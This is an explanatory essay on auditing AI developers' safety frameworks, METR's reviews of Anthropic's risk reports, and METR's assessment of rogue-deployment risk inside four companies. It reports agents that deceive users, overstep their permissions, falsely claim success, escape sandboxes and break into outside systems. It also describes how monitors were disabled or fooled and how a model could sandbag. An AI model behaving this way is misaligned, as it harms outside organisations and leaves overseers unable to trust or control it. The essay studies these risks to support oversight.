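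The 34 percent score is for the May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy. In February 2026 the company replaced it with a version without its promise to pause unilaterally. Stelling and colleagues did not score the new version, though they credit Anthropic with explaining the change at length. They are more critical of xAI, which between February and August 2025 changed "would" to "may" in several commitments and dropped a promise to have outsiders test its safeguards. Google DeepMind had given AI research running at twice its historical pace as an example of what would meet one threshold, but later removed the figure. A fixed list of criteria is a good way to catch this kind of retreat, which someone reading only the latest version would miss.

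### What MIRI's reviewers asked for

In April 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit known for its warnings about superintelligent AI, published *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, by Collman, Rogero and Brewer. The paper reviews the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. It is part of a series whose authors speak for themselves and not for MIRI. The review used OpenAI's December 2023 framework, which the company replaced in April 2025.

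Instead of giving marks, Collman and his co-authors asked four questions: how likely a developer is to fail to anticipate a dangerous capability, how likely it is to miss one that a model has acquired, how likely it is to have no adequate mitigation, and how large the residual risk is. They want probabilities as answers, including for dangers that nobody has thought of yet, but the questions otherwise resemble the four that an outcome-based auditor asks.

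The chances of failure at each step combine into a larger one, which separate marks do not show. Suppose a model has a dangerous capability. The developer has a 90 percent chance of having anticipated it, a 90 percent chance of detecting it if it was anticipated, and an 80 percent chance of mitigating it adequately if it was detected. The chance that all three steps succeed is about 65 percent, which leaves a 35 percent chance that the capability is not under control.

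Collman and colleagues think the developers are overconfident, particularly about detection. A test gives only a lower bound on what a model can do, since someone else may get more out of it later, and a capable model might deliberately underperform. They also object to how Anthropic handled highly persuasive AI. The company acknowledged the risk but left it out of its commitments because it did not understand the capability well enough. Yet in the same policy, Anthropic promised to make a compelling case that it was not overlooking any threat model with a substantial risk. Collman and colleagues think Anthropic could have justified the omission by estimating that the risk was below some percentage, but not by citing a lack of understanding.

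The three hold a strong prior belief that if anyone creates artificial superintelligence at the current level of understanding, the most likely outcome is disaster. They think nobody needs a detailed risk assessment to see this, and they suspect that developers avoid publishing estimates because honest ones would show an unacceptable risk. A more innocent possible explanation is that nobody knows how to calculate the estimates, but they are missing either way. SaferAI's scorers, who used a different method, found no company that stated its risk tolerance as a probability and a severity. OpenAI, for example, defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but did not say what probability of this it would accept.

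One objection is that a guess about unknown dangers could create false confidence, as the rating "Tolerable" did for the Nimrod. Collman and colleagues answer that sound engineering means putting a number on uncertainty, even if it is a guess, and revising it later. They point out that NASA often publishes its estimates of the risk of catastrophic failure and the thresholds at which it would stop. This is a good answer if the developer also publishes its reasoning, because without it "1 percent" is no easier to check than "acceptable".

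### From score to safety

Stelling and colleagues write that moving from the median to the 54 percent ceiling could make AI substantially safer, assuming that better frameworks are associated with lower risk. They do not test this assumption. In principle, a company could quickly get close to 54 percent by copying the best passages from its rivals' frameworks, without changing any of its safeguards.

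A high score shows that a company has made specific promises in public, but not that it keeps them. xAI released its Grok 4 model in July 2025 without a model card, the usual document describing a model and its test results, although its framework committed it to sharing evaluation results. The draft of that framework also set specific thresholds for hacking ability. Grok 4 exceeded them, and the final framework, published in August, dropped them.

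The score also does not establish that the promised measures are effective. SaferAI's scorers acknowledge that a company could earn marks for defining a threshold too high to catch a dangerous model. Larkfield, the invented developer whose monitoring tool never covered its agents' overnight runs, could have earned marks for describing the tool. The score does not account for how dangerous a company's models are, so a developer of weak models could score 8 percent and still pose less risk than the highest scorer. A company may also do more than it promises, so a low score does not necessarily mean that it manages risk poorly.

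The best defense of public scoring is that it is almost the only audit an outsider can run without access to the company. Outsiders can also attack the released version of a model, and Collman and colleagues say that protections against jailbreaks tend to fail within days or even minutes of release. But neither method reveals how a company monitors the models it uses internally or how well it protects their weights. Public scoring also leads developers to make more specific promises, which are easier to enforce. California, for example, can fine a developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework.

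That makes the score worth having, but it still measures what companies promise. It is most useful to an auditor who gets access, because the low marks suggest where to start. All twelve companies scored zero for a commitment to let outside evaluators write their findings without interference, so the auditor could ask to see the evaluators' contracts. Anthropic scored 25 percent for proof that its safeguards against misuse were sufficient, so an auditor there could ask how many of the testers' attacks got through.

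## Outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic publishes written arguments that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and it has let an outside nonprofit check several of them. The nonprofit, METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) in Berkeley, California, tests what AI models can do. Its reviews mostly address the auditor's second question, how the developer knows. METR has reviewed Anthropic's reports five times since October 2025 and has agreed each time that the risk was low, though in May 2026 it also found that Anthropic's evidence did not establish this.

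### What a risk report contains

Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) wrote the first report, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, as practice for duties Anthropic might later take on under its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. It covers sabotage risk, which Anthropic defines as the risk that a model acts on its own in ways that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. For example, a model might hide a weakness in the company's code for a later model to exploit.

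In February 2026, Anthropic began requiring itself to issue a risk report every three to six months, under version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Each report covers the company's threat models, evidence, mitigations and analysis of the risk, as Zvi Mowshowitz explains in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Anthropic promises only to "work towards a practice of" seeking outside review.

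Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) has 186 pages and covers misalignment (a model pursuing goals its developer did not intend), automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. In the part on misalignment, Anthropic builds its argument from eight numbered claims, much like a safety case. It claims, for instance, that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, and that severe misalignment nobody has noticed is very unlikely. Anthropic also lists ways it could be wrong, such as models recognizing tests more often than it believes.

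### October 2025: the pilot report

Anthropic argued in the pilot that the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. It gave three general reasons: Opus 4 was unreliable at complex tasks that took more than tens of minutes, could not reliably hide its reasoning during such tasks, and was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted across conversations. Anthropic then explained why each of nine paths to a catastrophe contributed little risk.

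METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) took about two months. Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report, a draft of its own internal review, and sample data from its tests. METR also asked Anthropic to confirm or deny each assumption it wanted to rely on, such as that nobody had trained the model to conceal an ability. It then asked for more detail on five topics.

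Anthropic changed one of its answers after METR asked for details. The question was how much training had penalized suspicious reasoning in the text Opus 4 writes before it acts. People and software read this text for signs of trouble, and a model penalized for suspicious reasoning may learn to leave it out while still acting on it. Anthropic first told METR that the amount of such pressure was negligible, and an auditor who only collected the completed list would have recorded that answer. After investigating further, Anthropic found that the amount might not have been negligible and revised parts of its report.

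METR agreed that the risk was low. Its main disagreement with Anthropic was about misaligned behavior that is closer to instinct than to planning. A model could act on a bad goal without putting that goal into words, and Anthropic's tests might not reveal this. METR thought such behavior was unlikely in a model as limited as Opus 4.

An earlier draft of METR's review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues. The final version lists 3 significant and 9 minor ones, largely because Anthropic had fixed problems in the meantime. This exchange improved Anthropic's report, but it also meant that METR was partly judging an argument it had helped to fix, which is a mild threat to its independence.

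### March 2026: Claude Opus 4.6

In February 2026 Anthropic gave a more capable model, Claude Opus 4.6, the same rating of "very low but not negligible". METR again saw a draft of the internal review and the unredacted text, including five passages that Anthropic withheld from the public. It also received answers to more than two dozen questions. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) accepts the rating but raises two major objections.

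METR's first objection was to Anthropic's tests for misalignment, which relied heavily on artificial scenarios. A model that recognizes a scenario as a test may behave better than it otherwise would, and Anthropic had not studied this in depth. METR also knew of minor misbehavior that the tests had missed, so it suspected they had missed more.

METR also objected that Anthropic had very little evidence about the upper limit of what the model could do on its own. The main evidence was a small survey of employees, which METR did not trust to catch a dangerous new ability. METR was therefore "uncertain" about Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from the tests. It added that it would have been less confident in its verdict if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident.

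Anthropic also told METR privately that an experiment testing whether the model could complete suspicious side tasks unnoticed had methodological problems and probably overstated the model's ability. This made METR slightly less worried about the model but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report contained undetected errors. METR (2026) also reviewed a revised version of the report, which it received on March 3 and expected Anthropic to publish in similar form.

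### May 2026: the argument about automated research

The same staff survey had a bigger role in the February 2026 risk report, where Anthropic considered what would happen if a model could do scientific research without people. Such a model might speed up work on AI or weapons beyond anyone's ability to control it. Anthropic concluded that the risk of this kind of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 or any weaker Anthropic model was very low.

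Anthropic starts with AI research, the field it knows best, and treats it as an early indicator for other fields. It reasons that if a model cannot automate AI research, the model probably can't automate other dangerous research either. Anthropic then claims that Opus 4.6 could not fully automate AI research and was not close to doing so, and that this was enough to consider the risk low for the time being.

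The evidence for the claim about Opus 4.6 was thin. The model had reached the top of the scale on most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work, so these tests could no longer be used to find the limits of its abilities. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it, and Anthropic reported that none of the 16 thought it could.

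For this review, METR received the survey questions, some results from Anthropic's monitoring for faster research, and an internal review of the report. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) explains that the survey could not support the conclusion because the lowest probability an employee could choose was "less than 50 percent". Sixteen people who all put the chance at 40 percent would have given the same answer as sixteen who put it at zero.

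How Anthropic collected the answers made this worse. Five of the 16 had initially chosen a higher probability. Anthropic contacted those five to clarify their answers, and reported that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It did not follow up in this way with people whose answers implied low risk. METR saw no sign of strong pressure, but it had only summaries of the conversations. Anthropic also told employees in the survey that it would use the results to rule a higher danger level in or out, and it put the crucial question in a table about abilities "we don't expect to see". METR's own randomized trials with software developers also led it to doubt that people can judge how AI affects their work.

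Even a better survey would have left a gap in the reasoning. METR pointed out that a model does not need to fully automate research to be dangerous. If it did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analyzed the results, progress could accelerate enormously even if people still chose the direction. METR also wanted an explicit argument for treating AI research as an early indicator, though it thought Anthropic was probably right to do so.

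METR rated the main claims separately, as follows.

| Anthropic's claim | Quality of the reasoning | Clarity of the information | Does METR agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 cannot fully automate research in key fields and is not close to it | Significant issues | Sufficient | Yes |
| This is enough to consider the risk low for now | Significant issues | Not rated | Uncertain |
| The risk of a catastrophe from automated research is very low | Significant issues | Sufficient | Yes |

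METR thus agreed with Anthropic about the model and about the risk, but not necessarily that one followed from the other.

The review suggests ways Anthropic could have repaired its argument. It could have given employees a "less than 1 percent" option or let them write in any percentage. It could have surveyed more people, worded the questions neutrally, and reported how long each person had used the model. It could also have compared models with human experts in several fields to support its choice of AI research as an indicator. METR also recommended tracking early signs of acceleration, such as how quickly algorithms become more efficient and how much the company spends on its research. These measurements would probably help more than a better survey because they don't depend on employees' impressions.

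METR wrote two versions of this review. In the original, it objected that one of the five employees Anthropic contacted had never answered the question directly, yet Anthropic had counted this person among those who thought the model fell short. A correct summary would have been fifteen answers below 50 percent, after the follow-up, and one missing answer. METR also objected that the report left out the word "modest" from its description of the software improvements, which made the survey result sound slightly stronger. It dropped both points from the updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct the text. It kept its criticisms of the survey and the reasoning, since rewording the report could not change what Anthropic had asked its staff. METR recommends that readers use the original version, which judges the report as Anthropic first wrote it.

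### False claims and unsupported claims

METR agreed, based on evidence from outside the report, that the risk was very low. METR's own tests had indicated that Opus 4.6 could not do research unaided, and after months of public use there were no credible reports of the model automating any dangerous field. Anthropic's private material, including examples of the model's mistakes, also supported this conclusion but was not enough by itself.

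Someone can accept a conclusion and reject the argument for it, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose an outsider starts with a 10 percent suspicion that the model can automate dangerous research. A survey like Anthropic's would give a reassuring result 90 percent of the time if the model can't do this, and 60 percent of the time if it can. A reassuring survey then lowers the suspicion only to about 7 percent. Suppose months of public use would also pass without an alarming report 95 percent of the time if the model can't do this, but only 10 percent of the time if it can. If the two kinds of evidence are independent, months without such a report lower the suspicion to below 1 percent. The conclusion that the model can't automate dangerous research is then well supported, but mostly by the public use rather than the survey.

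An auditor who finds that a claim of low risk is false should tell the developer to restrict the model or add mitigations. If the claim is only unsupported, the developer needs better evidence and should stop calling the risk low until it has some. The second finding matters even if the model turns out to be harmless, because a developer whose weak method goes unchallenged will probably use it again. The same survey could give the same reassuring result for a later model that was dangerous, and by then the developer could cite a record of successful reports.

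Much of the best evidence came from public use, so Anthropic did not have it when it released the model. Good results after a release can show that the decision turned out well without showing that the developer had good grounds for it.

Five of the 16 people Anthropic surveyed initially gave answers that did not rule out Opus 4.6 as a substitute for a colleague. Either this was not obvious to all of them, or they misunderstood the question and the survey was a poor way to settle it. This weakens the otherwise reasonable objection that Anthropic needed no elaborate study because its researchers used the model every day and could see that it was no substitute.

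A checklist audit would very likely have passed the February report. Anthropic had published it, named a threat model, stated a level of risk, cited evidence, surveyed its staff and conducted an internal review. Apart from the miscounted answer, METR had no significant complaint about how Anthropic presented its evidence. A checklist would catch the problem only if it included an item such as "How likely was this result if the model is dangerous?" and the auditor had the skill to judge the reply.

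### Two reviews of the August 2026 report

In August 2026 Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low". It kept its rating of the risk from automated research at "low", but with less confidence, according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). METR reviewed the report's sections on these two risks separately, with very different access for each.

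Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on October 20, worked only from the internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had engaged them before it announced broader access for independent evaluators. According to Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, they questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk was low. Reviewers who see only a document can check whether its reasoning is consistent, but they have little way to find an error like the one about training pressure in 2025. The agreement of Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes is therefore weaker evidence than METR's agreement with the pilot.

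For the section on automated research, METR analyzed internal company data over about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October, and interviewed employees, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Anthropic had claimed in August that AI made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026).

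METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), dated November 5, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. This goes further than the objection in May, which was only about how well Anthropic had argued its case.

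On the same day, METR published a companion study of how fast Anthropic's models were improving. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's central estimate was that they were improving about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the speedup to AI. The study does not directly refute Anthropic's August claim, because METR measured how fast the models improved and Anthropic was describing the speed of its research. The range also includes values well below a doubling.

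Readers cannot check the estimate because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, which had complained in May that Anthropic's evidence was too weak, had much better evidence in November but could not share it. It did publish a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. It also said that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have read it differently.

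ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a reply from Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic. He said that METR had been completely free to reach its own conclusions, many of which matched his. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risk that concerned METR. He said Anthropic was still weighing the tradeoff and would soon publish its own analysis.

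McCandlish's safety argument is serious, but the company also has a commercial interest in secrecy, and outsiders cannot tell how much each contributed to the secrecy. In 2025, METR judged the redactions to the pilot report small and justified. A second evaluator with access to the hidden evidence could check METR's judgment without making the details public.

### What METR had to take on trust

METR acknowledged after the pilot that it had assumed Anthropic was answering many questions in good faith, and that its methods would not hold up against a developer who tried to game the review. It could not directly verify the company's estimates of how much computing power had gone into its models. To test the written answers, METR asked to interview employees who had not seen them. Anthropic called for volunteers, but by the time METR finished, it had interviewed only one employee, whose account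 was broadly consistent with the company's answers.

Anthropic could also have vetoed the May and October 20 reviews but did not, and METR reports no redactions to either. An unused veto still matters, because readers can't know whether Anthropic would have allowed a harsher review. The May terms reduced this problem by letting METR say publicly, throughout the process, that a review was under way. METR wants future agreements to let companies remove confidential details but not block publication.

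METR is funded by donations and does not charge for its work, although developers give it access and free use of their models. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that critics doubt METR can act as a check on Anthropic while depending on the company's cooperation. Anthropic has said it will give six METR employees access much like that of its own staff. This would address METR's shortage of information, but METR would still depend on Anthropic's cooperation.

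The reviews also arrive late. METR began the May review on March 6 and published it on May 8, according to METR's *Updates* (2026). By then Anthropic had a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, that neither the risk report nor the review covered. The November review came almost four months after the date of the models it assessed.

A favorable review of one section does not show that the rest of the report is sound. METR did not review the February report's sections on chemical and biological weapons. In August, Anthropic disclosed that one of its filters had a gap that went unnoticed at the company for eleven months, and it raised its rating of the risk from known kinds of these weapons.

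All of these reviews began with an argument Anthropic had written, so they were better suited to finding weak reasoning than to finding threats the company had overlooked. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) instead presents the evaluators' own assessment of the risk from AI agents inside four developers.

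## METR's assessment of risk inside four AI companies

In late 2025, METR began planning regular assessments of whether the AI industry as a whole posed a significant near-term risk of losing control of its own systems. METR planned to examine each developer as a company instead of testing one model at a time, and to combine the results into public reports on the industry (METR, *November 2025 progress report*, 2025). The first, the Frontier Risk Report, covers February 16 to March 16, 2026, and was published on May 19 (METR, *Featured Research*). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part.

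METR studied the AI agents that these companies use for their own work, which may be more capable than any the public can buy. It assessed the risk of a "rogue deployment", which it defines as "a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission". For example, a programmer might ask an agent to fix a bug, and the agent might also start copies of itself on the company's spare machines and leave them running after the programmer goes home. A rogue deployment might not harm anyone at first, but the agents could later steal a model or tamper with research, and nobody would be in a position to stop them because nobody would know they were running.

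### From private reports to a public one

Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought (the unedited text that models write as they work on a problem). Each company also shared non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast the company was progressing. METR wrote a private report for each company. After the companies approved the non-public details that METR could disclose, it wrote the public report about all four.

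An assessment of a whole company covers the models that staff use before release, as well as changes between releases, such as weaker monitoring. METR can repeat it on a schedule. METR's *Progress Report March* (2026) describes this approach as much more promising for misalignment risks than the current practice of assessing single models when they go public.

METR chose which threat to assess, so the choice did not depend on what the companies had thought of. But the assessment covers only one family of threat models, which leaves out criminals who misuse a company's products and thieves who copy its model weights.

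### Means, motive and opportunity

METR sorted its evidence under three headings familiar from criminal investigations and reported two key facts under each. "Means" covers the harmful actions that agents could take, "motive" covers whether they might attempt them, and "opportunity" covers whether an attempt could succeed despite the safeguards. METR can judge motive in this sense from behavior, without deciding whether an agent wants anything.

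| Heading | What METR found |
|---|---|
| Means | Agents did significant engineering work at the companies, and could complete some software projects that would take human experts days or weeks. |
| Means | Agents were significantly weaker at strategic judgment, stealth and anticipating an adversary. |
| Motive | On hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits in order to finish, or to appear to have finished. |
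| Motive | Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power. |
| Opportunity | The most advanced models relied on written reasoning for hard tasks, so monitoring that reasoning was likely to work. |
| Opportunity | Real monitoring systems caught many harmful actions, but they varied in quality and an attacker could disable or fool them. |

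METR judged the agents' means using six benchmarks, four of them its own, and eight open-ended challenges that ranged from hacking METR's infrastructure to working out how to mimic sunlight. In one benchmark, MirrorCode, an agent must recreate a complex program in a different programming language without seeing the original code. Agents completed some MirrorCode tasks that would take a person weeks. They did this well where progress is easy to check, as it is when rewriting a program, looking for vulnerabilities or making code faster. On such tasks, an agent can test each attempt and try again. An agent trying to hide from its developer gets few second attempts, which may partly explain why engineering skill did not translate into stealth.

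To assess motive, METR considered recorded incidents, the incentives that the companies' training created, and experiments in which researchers train a flaw into a model to study it. It gave little weight to staged demonstrations of misalignment or to benchmarks that measure a model's tendencies, which is consistent with its objection to Anthropic's tests of Opus 4.6. METR did count the absence of known power-seeking as evidence, though the strength of that evidence depends on how carefully the companies were looking.

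The evidence about opportunity included information about how the companies had built their models, from which METR concluded that none of the companies' best models could do long step-by-step reasoning without writing it down. METR also tested models with the reasoning turned off and ran experiments on how misleading the written reasoning can be. The companies told METR that they had not intentionally trained the reasoning to look legible. METR had reason to treat such statements with care, because Anthropic had revised its answer to a similar question in 2025 after METR asked for details.

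The most direct test of a safeguard took place at Anthropic, where a METR researcher working inside the company played the part of a misbehaving model and tried to defeat its monitoring. The researcher disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort, but could plan in private, which current models cannot do. METR thought that monitors that could read the researcher's notes would have caught the attack almost immediately, and that it would therefore be very hard for current models to do the same. An Anthropic employee had started this collaboration separately from the risk assessment, and METR hoped to arrange similar ones at other companies. METR's evidence about monitoring at the other three companies seems to have come mainly from what those companies told it.

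A monitor that reads a model's reasoning can also be misled by it. Anthropic later tested such monitors on transcripts from its own 2026 incidents. They caught every incident in the test except one, in which the model's reasoning led the monitor to classify the real systems under attack as simulated. METR's finding still seems broadly right, but readable reasoning is a weaker safeguard than it first appears.

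### Small and robust rogue deployments

METR concluded that internal agents in February and March 2026 plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but did not have the means to make one highly robust. They could not have hidden one of significant scale from an active investigation by the company, or kept one running once the company made shutting it down a high priority.

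An agent needs means, motive and opportunity to start a rogue deployment, so an assessor can rule one out by showing that any of the three is missing. METR could not show this for small rogue deployments, but it could for robust ones, because the agents lacked the skill. This is a firmer basis for reassurance than a record without incidents, and METR reports that its access let it state the limit on the agents' skill without the caveats that earlier projects had needed.

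However, much of this reassurance came from the weakness of the companies' agents rather than from their safeguards. Larkfield, the invented developer, was in a similar position when its only defense was that the passwords had expired. Agents are also improving quickly, and METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

The conclusion also assumes that the company is already investigating. An agent that could not survive an investigation might still do damage before one begins. When OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI took at least a week from their first problematic behavior to realize that its own models were responsible, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. An auditor would therefore want to know how long each company takes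 to notice a problem, as well as whether it can then stop the agents.

"Plausibly" is also vague. One reader could take it to mean 5 percent and another 50 percent, and a company's board might respond very differently to the two figures.

### The catalogue of incidents

METR published the incidents it had used to judge motive in a catalogue, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*. METR included 44 cases in which an AI agent clearly acted against its user's intention and left out tests designed to provoke misaligned behavior.

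| Where the incidents came from | Number | How METR selected them |
|---|---|---|
| METR's tests of the companies' models | 18 | A quick review picked the most interesting cases. METR had found more than 100 solutions that it judged to be cheating. |
| Public documents | 24 | An AI agent searched for incidents, and METR kept every one with enough detail. Anthropic's system cards, the documents it publishes about new models, supplied 21, and an OpenAI blog post supplied 3. |
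| Companies in the assessment | 2 | The companies shared them anonymously. |

METR scored each incident on two scales. Overreach is how far the agent knowingly went beyond what the user intended, for example by breaking out of a sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment) or using resources it was not supposed to have. Deception is what the agent did to avoid detection, such as lying to the user or erasing evidence. Each scale has four tiers, based on how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. In the lowest tier, the agent stays within the task's bounds. In higher tiers, it subverts routine security or monitoring, and in the top tier it resists an active investigation or an attempt to shut it down.

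An AI model, Claude Opus 4.7, then placed each incident within its tier. Seven of the incidents came from that model's own system card, so the grader may not have been neutral. METR published the grading instructions and the individual scores, so readers can check for leniency.

Of the 44 incidents, 25 involved both overreach and deception. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. The agent did not effectively disable a monitor or erase evidence from the logs in any of them. METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught all 44, provided the company applied it.

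The catalogue is most useful to an auditor for identifying likely causes. Typically, an agent cannot complete a task honestly or within its permissions, so it cheats, falsely claims success or gets around the obstacle. Training that rewards apparent success may encourage this. An auditor can turn the pattern into a threat model and test it, for instance by giving an agent a task with no permitted solution and watching what it does. Anthropic added a test of this kind to its pre-release checks after its own agents attacked real systems.

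Nobody can calculate from the catalogue how often agents misbehave, because METR doesn't say how many runs had no incident. The rate would be about one in 2,300 if the 44 incidents came from 100,000 runs, but about one in 2.3 million if they came from 100 million. The 44 is also an incomplete count, since METR included only 18 cases from its own tests and knew of many more. Nor do the 25 cases with both overreach and deception mean that 57 percent of all incidents have both, because METR was choosing interesting cases and deception makes a case interesting.

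Readers cannot use the catalogue to compare companies either. Almost half of the incidents come from Anthropic's system cards, but a company that published nothing would have contributed none from public documents, however its agents behaved. If readers treated the number of incidents as a score, companies would have a reason to disclose less.

Similarly, the absence of agents that erased their traces does little to show that none did, because METR could collect only incidents that somebody had noticed, and an agent that successfully destroyed the evidence would probably have gone unnoticed. METR acknowledges that it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that the companies missed or did not report. The catalogue therefore shows that agents do these things, and roughly in what circumstances, but not how bad their behavior can get.

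### What the companies could withhold

METR did not need the four companies' approval for the public report. It considered this a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements, when it had to submit some evaluation reports for approval. METR sent the companies a draft one week before the planned publication date and made minor edits in response to their comments.

Two other terms gave the companies considerable influence. Until a company had approved the release of its non-public information, it could leave the pilot without anyone announcing that it had taken part. A company that expected an embarrassing result could therefore have withdrawn without readers of the report knowing. Even if no company did so, the possibility gave the assessor a reason to avoid upsetting participants.

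The companies could also redact or anonymize any non-public information about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it admits was a subjective judgment. It removed some interesting supporting details without telling readers where. METR says the report notes every omission that was important to its conclusions.

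METR acknowledges that it depends on good relations with the companies, and that this influenced its decision to offer a silent exit and made it reluctant to contest redactions. It left out some unflattering claims because they were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety. METR stands by its conclusions but says the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability.

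It is good practice for auditors to leave out weak and irrelevant claims, but METR itself decided which claims were weak and irrelevant, at a time when it had a reason to prefer saying less. Because METR also avoided comparing the companies, readers learn that monitoring varied in quality but not which company's was worst. Customers and regulators therefore cannot use the public report to decide which of the four controls its risk well. The private reports may contain this information, but their readers are the companies themselves.

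### The second exercise

METR tentatively planned to run a similar process in late 2026. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists a second exercise, dated August to October 2026. The dates match METR's 11-week study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. That study covered only one company and a narrower question. Four METR researchers carried it out, according to Mother Jones.

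METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, which suggests that the findings from February and March would quickly go out of date. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training did not explain the change. Anthropic employees who used the most capable internal model reported being on average about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. If they were right, most of that gain did not lead to faster improvement in the models. But METR collected these figures through interviews and informal polls, and its own earlier trials had led it to doubt such self-assessments.

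Anthropic had not released the models behind the acceleration, so an outsider who tested only public models would have missed part of the change. This supports METR's decision to assess companies from the inside. Readers could not check the results because of Anthropic's redactions, but METR had the right to say whether its findings depended significantly on the redacted material.

### Investigating Anthropic's incidents

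After the Hugging Face breach, METR proposed that AI companies log agent incidents systematically and let independent researchers lead, or at least thoroughly review, investigations of the worst ones. According to The Decoder, METR wants these investigations to establish which models were involved, what safeguards were active, how the agent's reasoning changed and whether it tried to deceive anyone. Investigators would then look for the root cause, an underlying condition without which the incident would not have happened. They would ask, for example, whether particular training runs had reinforced the behavior and whether the developer's planned fix would remove the cause.

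To answer these questions, investigators would need to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behavior. They could also remove parts of the training data and see whether the behavior changes. METR thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months, so it suggests that investigators could first publish the basic facts from a narrower one.

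In September 2026, Anthropic signed an agreement for METR to investigate four incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. The agreement gives METR wide-ranging access, including to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with the investigators. The first term is eight weeks. Both sides can agree to extend it, and Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR considers necessary. The Indian Express notes that this investigation is separate from the study of Anthropic's research speed.

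In August, while assembling material for METR's upcoming investigation, Anthropic staff noticed that the company's first search of its records had missed a set of transcripts, which included one of the four incidents. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further incident of similar severity. This gives some idea of the number of uneventful runs, which METR's catalogue lacks, although a run is little evidence of safety if the agent had no opportunity to do harm.

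METR can also examine the disputed cause of Anthropic's incidents. In July, Anthropic described the first three as closer to operational failures, because a misconfiguration had connected its models to the real internet. It later concluded that the models had also reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly, but it could not find a single root cause in their training. Both accounts may be partly right, since Anthropic still believes that properly isolated test environments would have prevented the incidents. But a company that accepted only the first explanation would fix the network without changing the model's behavior.

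### What METR proposes to assess now

METR's current proposal has three parts. For alignment, METR would examine a developer's internal incidents and whether training may be suppressing evidence of worse misalignment. For control, it would examine whether internal agents could do serious harm without being caught. It would also measure how much AI automation is speeding up the growth of the developer's capabilities.

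The alignment part addresses a weakness of the incident catalogue. Suppose a developer penalizes every lie it detects during training, and recorded lies fall by 90 percent. The model may have become more honest, or it may have learned to lie only where the developer does not detect it. METR could not tell which from the incident count alone, so it would also have to examine the training. METR could also ask how many runs each incident count came from, to calculate rates.

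The control part of the assessment covers a question similar to the auditor's, whether the mitigations work, and METR's test of Anthropic's monitoring shows one way to answer it. The measurement of acceleration indicates how soon METR would have to repeat the other two parts. All three parts depend on developers agreeing to take part.

Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, thinks talk of auditing is premature. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she argues that companies do not yet make structured, standardized claims about risk that an outsider could cleanly verify. Nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control, and training may teach models to do well on the available tests without making them safer. She wants evidence about risk to be public first, because people cannot develop safety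 standards if they must rely on judgments they cannot examine.

Her objection is strongest against an auditor who certifies that the risk of losing control is acceptably low. It is weaker against one who looks for specific failures, because finding that a monitor does not cover the agents' overnight runs does not require settled science. METR's pilot did some of this work, but readers still cannot see what it found at each company.

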